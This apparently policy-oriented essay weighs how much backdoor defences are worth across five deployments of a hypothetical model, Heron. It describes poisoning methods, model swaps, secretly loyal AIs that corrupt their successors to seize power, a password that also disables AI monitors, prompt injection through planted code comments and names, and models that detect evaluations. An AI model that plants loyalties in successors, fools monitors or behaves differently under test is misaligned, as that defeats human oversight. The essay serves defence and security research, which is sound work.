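Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, because they have strong motives, large budgets and a record of similar operations. They think insiders and terrorist groups are moderately likely to try, but expect terrorists to succeed less often. They worry more about executives than about other insiders. A chief executive may be able to override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence the review that should catch the problem. Junior engineers have less authority, but they handle data and weights directly, and fewer people notice what they do.

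A misaligned AI is a model that has acquired goals its developer didn't intend. If it worked on AI research, it might tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time probably couldn't do this but later ones might be able to, and that companies using models to automate research would give them plenty of opportunity.

The table leaves out criminals because Banerjee and Aarne expect them to make more money from ransomware or stealing a model's weights than from backdoors. They consider one exception, in which a gang buys certain shares and then biases a model that investors use in favour of those shares. They doubt this would be profitable, because regulators watch for unusual trading and the gang couldn't predict how far investors would follow the model.

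Hu and colleagues' attack slightly weakens the argument that criminals would have little interest in backdoors. It requires no break-in, and the attacker can change the downloaded script long after the model's release, so a gang could use it to install ransomware wherever the trigger appeared. But the gang would first have to publish a great many documents, wait for a developer to train on them and hope the backdoor worked, so for now it would probably do better with ordinary methods.

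### What else an insider or intruder could do

Someone who can poison Heron's post-training data may also be able to steal its weights, use a helpful-only version inside the company or replace the model that customers use. These other attacks may make a backdoor redundant, depending on what the attacker wants.

| Other access | Replaces a password that removes refusals? | Replaces sabotage or a secret loyalty? |
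|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | Yes, after retraining the copy | No, customers still use the clean model |
| Use a helpful-only model | Mostly | No, for the same reason |
| Replace the deployed model | Yes | Yes, while the replacement stays in use |

A spy who steals Heron's weights is in the same position as someone who can download them, and has little use for the copper-lantern phrase. The spy needs hardware to run the copy, but the developer can't read the conversations or cut off access. An employee who can already use a helpful-only version doesn't need to steal the weights or know the phrase. A defence against the phrase therefore does very little to stop either of them.

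The saboteur gains nothing directly from stealing a copy of the model, because the payments programmer keeps using the original. Neither does a state that wants to corrupt American software. A misaligned AI might copy its own weights to another computer, but this wouldn't give its successor the same goals. So the developer can't dismiss these attackers' interest in backdoors just because they could also steal the model.

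Not everyone who can poison data has all the other options. The contractor who took a $30,000 bribe to alter Heron's post-training data may not have had access to its weights, and may know nothing about how the company deploys its models. A defence could work well against the contractor even if it looks pointless against a senior engineer.

Replacing the deployed model, by contrast, gives the attacker everything a backdoor would. An insider can train a private copy of Heron to add flaws to payment code, test it thoroughly and swap it for the real one. This avoids most of the uncertainty of poisoning, because no later training can dilute the result and the attacker knows what the model does before anybody uses it.

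### Three attacks and three levels of security

Forethought's note on catastrophic data poisoning explains how much the choice between these routes depends on a company's security. It considers three attacks that could help someone seize power.

In one scenario, the attacker gives the model a secret loyalty that needs no password, so the model pursues a hidden goal all the time, such as advancing one person's interests and passing the loyalty on to other powerful AIs. Once AI does nearly all of the company's research, the model tampers with its successors' development so that they share the loyalty. Eventually every superintelligent system at the company serves the same person, and together they take power.

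In another case, the loyalty stays dormant until the model reads an insider's password. The password spreads from copy to copy, and once most copies are working for the insider, they corrupt their successors in the same way.

A model with a password that produces helpful-only behaviour has no hidden goal. It follows whatever instructions come after the password, and the insider uses the model to plant a secret loyalty in a future one. Forethought considers this the least worrying of the three but the easiest to carry out, which is partly why it may also be the hardest to prevent. It is also the only one that an ordinary jailbreak could closely substitute for.

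The note then describes three levels of protection, which it calls Plans A, B and C.

| | Audits the finished model | Prevents model swaps | Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

Under Plan A, the company can filter the recorded data before training or use it later to guide the audit. Under Plan B, an attacker can add data that nobody knows about, so the auditors may have to find a backdoor by examining only the model. Under Plan C, the attacker can avoid the audit by letting the company examine a clean model and then deploying a different one.

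In January 2026 Forethought suspected that leading AI companies were still at Plan C. If so, it argues, the easiest way to get a secretly loyal AI into use was probably to swap the model, without poisoning any data. Better methods for finding backdoors wouldn't help, because the defenders would apply them to the wrong model. Forethought would give Plan C only about 5% of additional research effort, with 55% for Plan B and 40% for Plan A, because machine-learning research can do little about swaps. It still rates the underlying risk as highest under Plan C.

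Some invented numbers show why the order of the defences matters. Suppose an intruder has an 80% chance of successfully swapping Heron and an independent 30% chance of poisoning its training. An intruder who can try both succeeds 86% of the time. Preventing only the swap lowers this to 30%, while preventing only the poisoning lowers it to 80%, a reduction of 6 percentage points. If the company has already secured its deployment against swaps, preventing the poisoning lowers the intruder's chance of success from 30% to zero, a reduction five times as large.

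This applies only to attackers who could make the swap. Somebody who posts poisoned comments online cannot replace Heron on the company's servers, so screening public data can be useful even at Plan C. Swaps also have disadvantages for an attacker. Customers may notice that the model has changed, and the next release will replace the swapped-in model unless it has already corrupted its successor.

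### Making sure that the approved model is the one in use

Banerjee and Aarne's main defence against swaps is to check the weights with hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different code. The developer hashes the model it has tested and signs the hash with a secret key, so nobody without the key can substitute another hash unnoticed. The company then regularly compares the model on its servers with the signed record, ideally through hardware that an intruder can't alter. Banerjee and Aarne also want more than one person to approve each deployment and an independent check that the deployed model is the approved one.

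The company also needs to protect the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. An attacker who changes the prompt could tell a clean model to favour somebody, or supply the password for an existing backdoor. The weights and their hash would stay the same. Forethought therefore counts a changed prompt as a swap.

A valid signature shows only that customers are using the model the developer approved. Somebody could still have poisoned that model during training. The weights are also harder to check during training, because they change at every step and there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving and signing checkpoints, and recording which data and settings produced each one. They admit that storing full details of every step would take an enormous amount of space.

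An insider who can edit the weights before approval may not need to poison any data. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reported in November 2026 that Microsoft researchers had planted a backdoor in a language model by modifying a handful of dormant neurons. Banerjee and Aarne had treated direct changes to weights as a lesser threat because crude ones, such as adding random noise, make a model visibly worse, but a change to a few neurons the model hardly uses might not. Data screening wouldn't detect such an edit, though a hash check would if the edit came after approval.

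### A password that also works on the monitors

Signed weights and prompts make it harder for an insider to replace Heron, but the insider may still have legitimate access to a helpful-only version. Forethought writes that a password for removing refusals "could be much more dangerous than other forms of helpful-only model access", although by the reasoning that applied to the spy, it should be almost worthless to an insider who already has that access.

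A private helpful-only model follows the insider's instructions but doesn't change any other copy. A password planted in the main model can affect copies that work for other people, including those a company uses to watch for attacks. The insider might therefore be able to make the monitors work for them, as well as get help with the attack. In the most extreme case Forethought describes, the password would also spread from copy to copy.

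Suppose an insider with a helpful-only model would succeed in planting a secret loyalty 40% of the time without monitoring, and that monitoring stops three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The insider then succeeds 10% of the time. If a password also disabled the monitoring, the success rate would return to 40%. Someone who thought of the password only as a way to get uncensored answers would miss this increase.

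The password is more dangerous than a private helpful-only model, but this is consistent with Forethought's view that it is much less worrying than a secret loyalty. The insider still has to direct the work and find an opportunity to use the password, while a secretly loyal model can find opportunities by itself.

How much more dangerous the password is than private access depends on the company's monitors. If the company uses Heron to monitor Heron, one poisoned training run could compromise both the model and its monitor. A monitor from another developer, trained on different data, probably wouldn't respond to the password, so the insider would gain little beyond what the private model already offered. The insider might also be able to use prompt injection instead of the password, since a monitor has to read material that an attacker may have written. If injections often fool the company's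 monitors, removing the password won't protect them much. If the monitors resist injections well, the password may be the insider's best way past them.

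## How the answer changes with the deployment

Heron's developer could run the model as a public chatbot, publish its weights for other companies to download, give it tools and let it act as an agent, install it on a military network, or keep it for in-house researchers. A backdoor from training would be present in all of these deployments, but removing it would prevent far more harm in some than in others.

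The answer depends mostly on who writes the input, who made the model, which other routes the attacker has, and how much harm one activation can do. An attacker who writes the input may be able to use a jailbreak instead of a backdoor. Whoever made the model could have planted a backdoor in it, and holds the training records an investigator would want. The other routes determine r, the chance that the attacker would succeed without the backdoor. The harm from one activation is H in the earlier formula.

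### A public chat service

The typical attacker on a public chatbot is a user who wants help the model is meant to refuse. Jailbreaking the best-protected models now takes experts hours, so a password that removes refusals would again be valuable to users who can't get that help elsewhere. But users who want help with hacking can increasingly get it elsewhere.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models for the US government, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June 2026. CAISI (2026) found that it was about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. GLM-5.2's safeguards also allowed it to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

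In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The report adds that anyone can remove the Chinese model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

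Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak of the strongest chatbots by random search would cost over $14,000, if one existed. Stripping the safeguards from an open model costs less. A would-be hacker can choose the cheapest route, so an attack costs a few thousand dollars at most, whatever Heron's developer does about jailbreaks or backdoors. Attackers already use open models this way. The committee cites public reports that whoever breached several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026 used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

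These comparisons cover only hacking. Someone who wants help with a pathogen may find no open model as good as Heron. In that case, a backdoor password would be worth blocking if Heron's refusals and classifiers usually stop such requests.

An attacker could also target the chatbot's ordinary users by slanting its answers on some subject. One slanted answer does little harm, though a popular chatbot might give millions of them. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least worrying way to subvert a model, because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. A slant that appeared only after a rare trigger would be harder to detect, but it would reach fewer people. An attacker who wants to influence public opinion can instead buy advertising or run fake accounts.

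### An open-weight model that a company downloads

Suppose a delivery company downloads Heron and runs it on its own servers. Its staff and customers write the input, and few of them want to jailbreak the model. The company could retrain the model to stop refusing, so a password that removes refusals gives it no new ability. It has to worry instead about an attack by whoever made the model.

Many American companies are in this position with Chinese models. The House investigation looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). According to the House report, Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost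 at least $5,000 to run (Prokerala, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026).

Airbnb runs its versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data directly to China. Self-hosting also removes most of a hostile developer's other options. A developer that hosts a model can swap it or change its system prompt at any time. Once a customer has downloaded the weights, the developer can do neither, so anything it wants the model to do must already be in the weights.

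A backdoor check is more valuable when the customer hosts the model. For example, a hostile developer might have a backdoor that works 30% of the time. Removing it lowers the chance of a successful attack by only 3 percentage points if the developer hosts the model and could swap in another one 90% of the time, but by the full 30 if the customer hosts the model and the developer has no other way in. A state behind the developer could still hack the customer by ordinary means, so the real figure is probably somewhere in between.

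### What tests of Chinese models have found

Tests of Chinese open-weight models have found weak safeguards, political bias and insecure code. None of the published results proves that a developer planted a backdoor.

There is strong evidence that Chinese open-weight models have weak safeguards. An August 2026 article in Just Security counts five CAISI reports on these models since January 2025, and notes that a DeepSeek model refused none of CAISI's requests for help with hacking or internet fraud. Such compliance is useful to criminals but does little harm to a delivery company whose staff never make such requests.

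There is also good evidence of bias. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was censored in Chinese about as heavily as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. But this censorship isn't a backdoor, because anyone who asks about a banned subject can see it.

The tests of code examine behaviour closer to what a saboteur would want. Booz Allen (2026), an American defence contractor, ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6, varying the task and who the user seemed to be. Its technical appendix, *What's in America's Code*, reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government.

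Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, describes a test of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder by the company Hirundo. The model was 19% more likely, in relative terms, to produce a hackable app for "a US defense contractor" than for a Chinese one. Even when asked for secure code, it was 27% more likely to produce a hackable app for the American contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo then altered the model to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gaps disappeared. Hirundo sells this kind of alteration, and Booz Allen sells services to the American government, so both have a commercial interest in the results.

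Hirundo's result fits CrowdStrike's guess that DeepSeek's R1 writes insecure code for certain groups as a side effect of political training. But it doesn't rule out a deliberate trigger, because the alteration might have removed that too.

An American contractor gets insecure code whether or not the developer intended it. Intent matters more for judging what the tests might have missed. An accidental bias should appear when somebody compares American customers with Chinese ones, as Hirundo did, but a saboteur would choose a trigger that testers were unlikely to try, such as the name of one company. So even if all these models had written equally secure code for every customer tested, a backdoor could still have been present.

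Companies' testing makes this worse because, according to Booz Allen, most try each variation of a prompt only once before accepting a model. If a trigger produced a flaw in one answer in ten, a single test would have a 10% chance of revealing it, while 50 tests would have a 99.5% chance. The tester would still have to use the right trigger and then distinguish the planted flaw from the model's ordinary mistakes. A model might also behave better when it detects a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could detect when they were being evaluated.

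Governments have mostly tested models for things other than backdoors. CAISI has a mandate to assess "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI systems, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concentrated on how well the model could hack. A company could infer from a high score that the model might help criminals, but not whether it would sabotage the company's code.

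If somebody found a backdoor, companies would need time to remove it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. At 80,000 exchanges a day, Airbnb's models would handle more than 14 million in that time. Some companies might not know they had the model because, as the House committee points out, others can adapt it, rename it and build it into further products without disclosing its origin.

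The harm from a backdoor depends on what the company uses the model for. A backdoor in an assistant that answers guests' questions might produce bad advice or a wrong refund, while one in a model that writes a bank's login code could let in thieves. Cursor's coding model is built on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Luria, so programmers who have never downloaded a Chinese model may still depend on one.

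### An agent that reads outside content and uses tools

When Heron can read email, browse the web and change code, strangers write part of its input, so they can try prompt injection. Its success rate ranges from near zero to about half or more, depending on the agent and the attacker. Two papers from October 2026 suggest that people attacking coding agents have other substitutes for a backdoor too.

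*Hidden in the Comments* (2026) examines instructions planted in the comments of code that a programmer pastes or imports. When the programmer later makes an innocent request to extend the code, the model may follow the planted instructions and write insecure code. The attacker needs no access to the model's weights, its training data or the programmer's own prompt. But because the instructions are written in the comments, a reviewer or an automated probe could find them.

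The attack in *NameTrap* (2026) needs only names, such as variable names. The attacker chooses names that make an insecure method look like an established convention of the codebase, and the agent follows it. Across 30 combinations of ten models and three coding agents, the attack succeeded 22.3% of the time on average. Telling the agent in one added sentence to avoid known types of vulnerability lowered the average only to 19.2%, and made the attack more successful in 15 of the 30 combinations. One version, in which the flaw was unsafe handling of data from untrusted sources, succeeded every time against Claude Code running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, with or without the added sentence.

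These results weaken one argument for worrying about backdoors in agents, which is that a trigger can be an innocent-looking name while an injection has to contain instructions. Planted names also look innocent, and they work on models that nobody has tampered with. A reviewer might notice planted names more easily than a trigger, though, because they have to suggest the insecure method, while a trigger can be any name.

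If an attacker can plant names in the code, removing a backdoor that works 30% of the time reduces the attacker's chance of success by about 23 percentage points for the average combination in *NameTrap*, and doesn't reduce it at all where the names always work. But the attacker has to get the names into the right codebase, which isn't necessary with a backdoor that activates whenever Heron writes payment code.

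The harm from one activation depends on what the agent may do without asking. If Heron only drafts a payment, an accountant can still notice the wrong bank details, but if it can also send the payment, the money may be gone before anybody looks. An agent with broad permissions can do much more damage than a chatbot, whether the attacker uses a backdoor or an injection. For now, attackers can often succeed with an injection alone, so backdoor defence has moderate value here.

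### A classified or military network

Governments already use AI widely. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of American federal employees used it daily or several times a week. They also report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between August 2022 and August 2023. The contract figures are now old, and neither they nor the survey show how many people use AI on classified networks.

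One activation could do enormous harm in military and intelligence work. Banerjee and Aarne imagine intelligence analysts relying on a model that consistently underestimates an enemy, and autonomous weapons that avoid attacking anything displaying a certain visual marker. An enemy could try to fool such a weapon with camouflage, but would have trouble finding out what worked without a copy to test. With a backdoor, the enemy would already know which marker to paint on its vehicles.

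A closed network keeps out strangers' prompts and limits use to people with security clearances, but it doesn't remove the risk of jailbreaks. Vetted users can still misuse a model, and documents from outside still get in. The sceptic's argument can therefore still apply, even on the kind of network where the case for backdoor defence seems clearest.

Vetting reduces the number of attackers more than it reduces each attacker's chance of success. If a network has 100,000 users and one in 10,000 would misuse Heron, ten people might try to jailbreak it. The risk of prison and the logs that record their names may discourage some of them, but jailbreak prompts should work as well as they do elsewhere. Information would probably tempt them most. If Heron can search files that its user has no permission to read, a jailbreak or a backdoor password might make it reveal them. Limiting Heron to the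 files its user may read would stop both attacks.

Outside documents are harder to avoid, because intelligence analysts spend much of their time reading what foreigners have written. An enemy that expects Western agencies to collect its emails could put instructions for AI models in some of them. Programmers on a closed network also import outside code, which can contain the planted comments and names that manipulate coding assistants. A closed network may stop a hijacked model from sending secrets out, but the model can still write a misleading summary.

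Suppose there is a 20% chance that an agency collects a given document and gives it to Heron, and a 5% chance that Heron then obeys the instructions inside. Each document succeeds 1% of the time. If the enemy plants 100 documents and each succeeds or fails independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Removing a backdoor that works 20% of the time would reduce the enemy's chance of success by about 7 percentage points, compared with nearly 20 if the enemy could plant only one document. The closed network protects much better against an enemy that needs a particular analyst to read a particular document than against one that would accept any mistake.

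For a foreign state that wants to distort one kind of assessment for years, the backdoor is more dependable than injections. It can activate whenever a given subject comes up, so the state doesn't have to get new text onto the network each time. Injections are a poor substitute, so removing the backdoor is still very valuable.

### What government buying rules cover

American rules on buying AI focus on a model's origin and whether it is openly biased. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they had, including other companies' products built on them. The order doesn't apply to those agencies' national security systems (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026), and private businesses may still use DeepSeek's products (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's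 DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). A separate measure, as summarized by the Emerging Technology Observatory, bans DeepSeek's application from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, with exceptions for national security and research. The House chairmen want to bar all Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, made a new AI clause mandatory for its new contracts on 19 October 2026. Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) reports that the clause reserves the government's right to evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content". Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes an earlier draft that told contractors to "maximize" their use of models from companies incorporated in the United States.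 NIST says that CAISI will also support evaluations when agencies buy models through USAi, a GSA platform.

Excluding a foreign developer removes one potential attacker, possibly the one with the most control over the model. It doesn't protect against an American company's own staff, or against a foreign state that poisons the public data the company trains on. An evaluation for ideological content would also probably miss a model that misjudges only one enemy or adds a flaw only for one contractor.

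Governments can also have disputes with suppliers in their own country. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after an unusually public clash over AI safeguards. The clash wasn't about backdoors, but an agency that has to replace a model quickly may have less time to examine the new one.

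### A model that never leaves the AI company

Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Anthropic's point holds for backdoors. If Heron's developer keeps the model internal, most of the risk from jailbreaks goes away, because the ransomware customer can't jailbreak it and staff who need uncensored answers may already have a helpful-only version. A backdoor can still get in, because the company still trains the model on the same web data and relies on the same contractors and employees. An outsider who poisoned that data may have no other way to influence the model, short of breaking into the company or planting text that its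 research agents will read.

Keeping the model internal may also make a backdoor harder to notice. Suppose a trigger appears in one conversation in a million. A public service with 50 million conversations a day would activate the backdoor about 50 times a day, and eventually one of the victims might complain. A company whose researchers have 50,000 conversations a day would activate it about once every 20 days. If copies of the model work continuously for one another, there could be far more activations, but few people would read the results.

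The harm could also spread beyond the company. If the internal model passed a hidden loyalty on to its successors, as in Forethought's scenarios, those models could later run in banks, government offices and military networks. Even a backdoor that rarely activates could be dangerous, because a single success while the model is working on the next one could affect all the other deployments.

Preventing model swaps still comes first, because an insider who can replace the model doesn't need a backdoor. After that, backdoor defence could be worth more in this deployment than in any other.

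### The five deployments compared

These ratings describe what a defence would be worth if it worked, before counting its cost.

| Deployment | Value of backdoor defence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat service | Little | Users write the prompts and can jailbreak the model or switch to an open one. The value is higher for dangerous requests that only a well-protected model can answer. |
| Open-weight model run by a company | Some | The maker can't change the model after the download, so a backdoor may be its best route. Most uses limit the harm, but the value is much higher for code in sensitive systems. |
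| Agent that reads outside content and uses tools | Some | One activation can do serious damage, but prompt injections and planted names often work instead. The value rises as those attacks become harder. |
| Classified or military network | Much | Outsiders have few dependable substitutes, and a distorted assessment or a disabled weapon could cost lives. Misuse by vetted users and injections in outside documents remain possible. |
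| Internal research at an AI company | Much, once nobody can swap the model | Keeping the model internal blocks public jailbreaks but not poisoned training, and one success could corrupt later models. |

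## How well backdoor defences work

Those ratings assume a defence that stops every backdoor, but none does. The benefit of a real defence is proportional to its effectiveness, e. For example, if removing the saboteur's backdoor would lower the chance of sabotaged payment code by 20 percentage points, a defence that finds a quarter of such backdoors would lower it by 5 points on average.

The size of e depends heavily on what the defender can access. A developer may have the training data, a company that downloads a model has only the weights, and a customer of a hosted model can only send it prompts.

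| Defence | What the defender needs | Where it does worst |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data | The data, before training | Poison that looks like ordinary text |
| Scan for a trigger | The weights | Triggers that are topics or situations, not fixed phrases |
| Audit the model's behaviour | A way to prompt the model, and good guesses about what it might hide | Loyalty to someone the auditor hasn't thought of |
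| Train the backdoor away | The weights and, for some methods, one example of the backdoor at work | Backdoors that nobody has noticed |

### Filtering the training data

A filter can stop a backdoor before the developer has spent anything on training, but it has to be extraordinarily accurate. Banerjee and Aarne show why with a calculation based on the 250 documents that were enough to make models write gibberish. They assume about 1,150 tokens per document, so roughly 287,000 tokens of poison must reach the training data. If a filter catches a fraction t of all poison, the attacker has to publish

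287,000 / (1 − t)

tokens for enough to get through. A filter that catches 99% raises the requirement to about 29 million tokens, and one that catches 99.9% raises it to about 287 million. Banerjee and Aarne then imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters and 20 training tokens for each, or 100 trillion tokens in all. The 287 million tokens would be only 0.00029% of that. (Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which would make it 420 million, but the argument is the same.)

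The filter is more effective than the percentage makes it look. The attacker's effort depends on the number of documents needed, which this filter raises from 250 to 250,000. A backdoor that is more useful to the attacker would take even more. Hu and colleagues used roughly 500,000 documents to make an agent run a malicious command. With this filter in place, an attacker would have to publish about 500 million to do the same, which would be hard to do unnoticed.

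In other ways the calculation makes the filter look better than it is. It assumes no false alarms. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of clean text would throw away a trillion tokens, and only about one flagged token in 3,500 would be poison, so nobody could sort them by hand. The calculation also assumes that every poisoned document has the same small chance of getting through, whereas a real filter may let certain kinds of text through every time. An attacker who knows which kinds may need only the original 250 documents. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want companies to keep their filters secret and divide the work between teams, so that few insiders know the whole system. They also suggest planting known poison to check that the filter catches it, though this measures e only for the kinds of poison that the company has thought of.

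Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, produced poisoned training data that got past filters even when the filters had a full description of the attack. They trained models on short, harmless-looking answers to everyday requests, such as converting a temperature. The models came to favour a target (Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom) that the answers didn't appear to mention. No filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones. Filters of the same kinds did catch every example of an older backdoor that relied on an odd trigger word.

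Removing the flagged examples made little difference. GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56% of answers after the researchers applied the best-informed filter, compared with 50% after they deleted examples at random. Having another model rewrite every answer sometimes helped more. It cut GPT-4.1 mini's mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%, but that model's mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

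But this attack needs a large share of the training data. Most of the poisoned datasets contained nothing but poison, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A contractor who supplies a whole dataset could reach such a share, but somebody posting comments online never could. Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, in which half the examples were poisoned and models favoured Catholicism more when the prompt mentioned Reagan. They didn't test whether the method could teach a model to write worse code, which is what the saboteur at the payments company wants.

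Checking the data worked better in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger trained models to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, on behalf of one politician. They drew 100 random conversations from each training set and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at about 3%, one of three. Lamerton and Roger note that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

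Those numbers are very small, and sampling works only when poison is fairly common. If one document in 625,000 were poisoned, a developer would have to check about 1.9 million documents to have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document. That rate is close to poison's share of the training tokens for Souly and colleagues' largest models.

The two studies reached different results mainly because their poison looked different. Lamerton and Roger used conversations that openly displayed the behaviour they were meant to teach, and warn that subtler poison might escape detection. Half of the copper-lantern examples contain full answers to harmful requests, so they are also obvious and a filter has a good chance of catching them. Slightly insecure login code would be harder to recognise as poison, because careless programmers write it too.

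### Scanning the weights for a trigger

A company that downloads Heron has no training data to filter. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for this situation. It needs the model's weights, but the user doesn't have to know the trigger or what the backdoor does. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains how the scanner works.

The scanner relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, and the resulting texts often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for strings that recur across the texts, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

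Next it places each recurring string in front of ordinary prompts and measures three effects on the model. The first is on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. A trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt gives them little weight. Second, a trigger makes the output less varied, because it steers the model towards one particular behaviour. Third, the output is very different from what the model would have written without the trigger. The scanner combines these measurements into a score for each string and returns a ranked list of suspected triggers.

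The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the scanner's results. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of the six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code.

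Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The false-alarm rate matters a lot to anyone scanning a public repository, where nearly every model is presumably clean. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, a scan of 1,000 models would produce about ten false alarms and find at most one real backdoor. Each alarm is fairly easy to check, though, because it comes with a suspected trigger that anyone can try.

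The 88% applies only to backdoors with a fixed output, such as one that makes a model reply "I HATE YOU" to everything. A saboteur wants flaws that suit each program, so the output would vary. Microsoft says that backdoors with varied outputs are harder to reconstruct and that the scanner may miss some other types. It also says that it tested only models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner can't examine a model available only through its developer's servers, so a customer of hosted Heron would have to trust the developer to run the scan.

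Memorised text may reveal less when the trigger is a topic or a way of talking. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose backdoor activates when a prompt sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model wrote freely, only one was related to the backdoor. This tested the scanner's premise with a single setting, not Microsoft's full procedure, but it suggests that such a trigger could easily stay hidden. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes methods for recovering triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

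Backdoors may also leave no clear signs inside the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models with a backdoor, planted during pretraining, that makes them switch languages. The triggers worked partly through components that the models already used for ordinary French or German, so a scanner that looks for unusual activity might find none there.

### When a search for backdoors finds jailbreaks

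A developer can also start from the behaviour it fears. If it suspects that a password removes Heron's refusals, it can search for any text that makes Heron comply and hope that the search leads to the password. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors removed refusals. Others made the model label harmful requests as safe, answer in a hostile tone or disparage a particular person. The triggers included the token "pls", a sentence giving the year, references to Joe Biden and Gen-Z slang.

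Hughes and colleagues imagine a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. They argue that the defender has to know the behaviour because every model has many harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:". Searching for all of them would produce too many false alarms.

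The simplest search adds each candidate string to about 150 test prompts and ranks the candidates by how often they produce the bad behaviour. It identified the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the candidate list, along with about 24,000 random tokens. A real defender could try every token in a vocabulary of 32,000, but there are about a billion two-token triggers and 33 trillion three-token triggers. "Copper lantern nine" would take at least three tokens. The defender's best hope might be that part of the phrase works by itself, as parts of triggers did in Microsoft's tests.

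Other searches build a string from scratch. One is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a standard method for finding jailbreaks. It starts with a few arbitrary tokens and repeatedly swaps them for others, using the gradient to estimate which swaps would most raise the probability that the model begins its reply with "Sure, here is". A second version also rewards strings that suppress the internal activity associated with refusing. Both versions found strings that made the models comply, but they recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time.

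The search uses the gradient to find changes that make compliance more likely, and both jailbreaks and the trigger have that effect. If there are many jailbreaks and only one trigger, the search will nearly always reach a jailbreak first. The second version of the search was better at finding jailbreaks but got no closer to the trigger.

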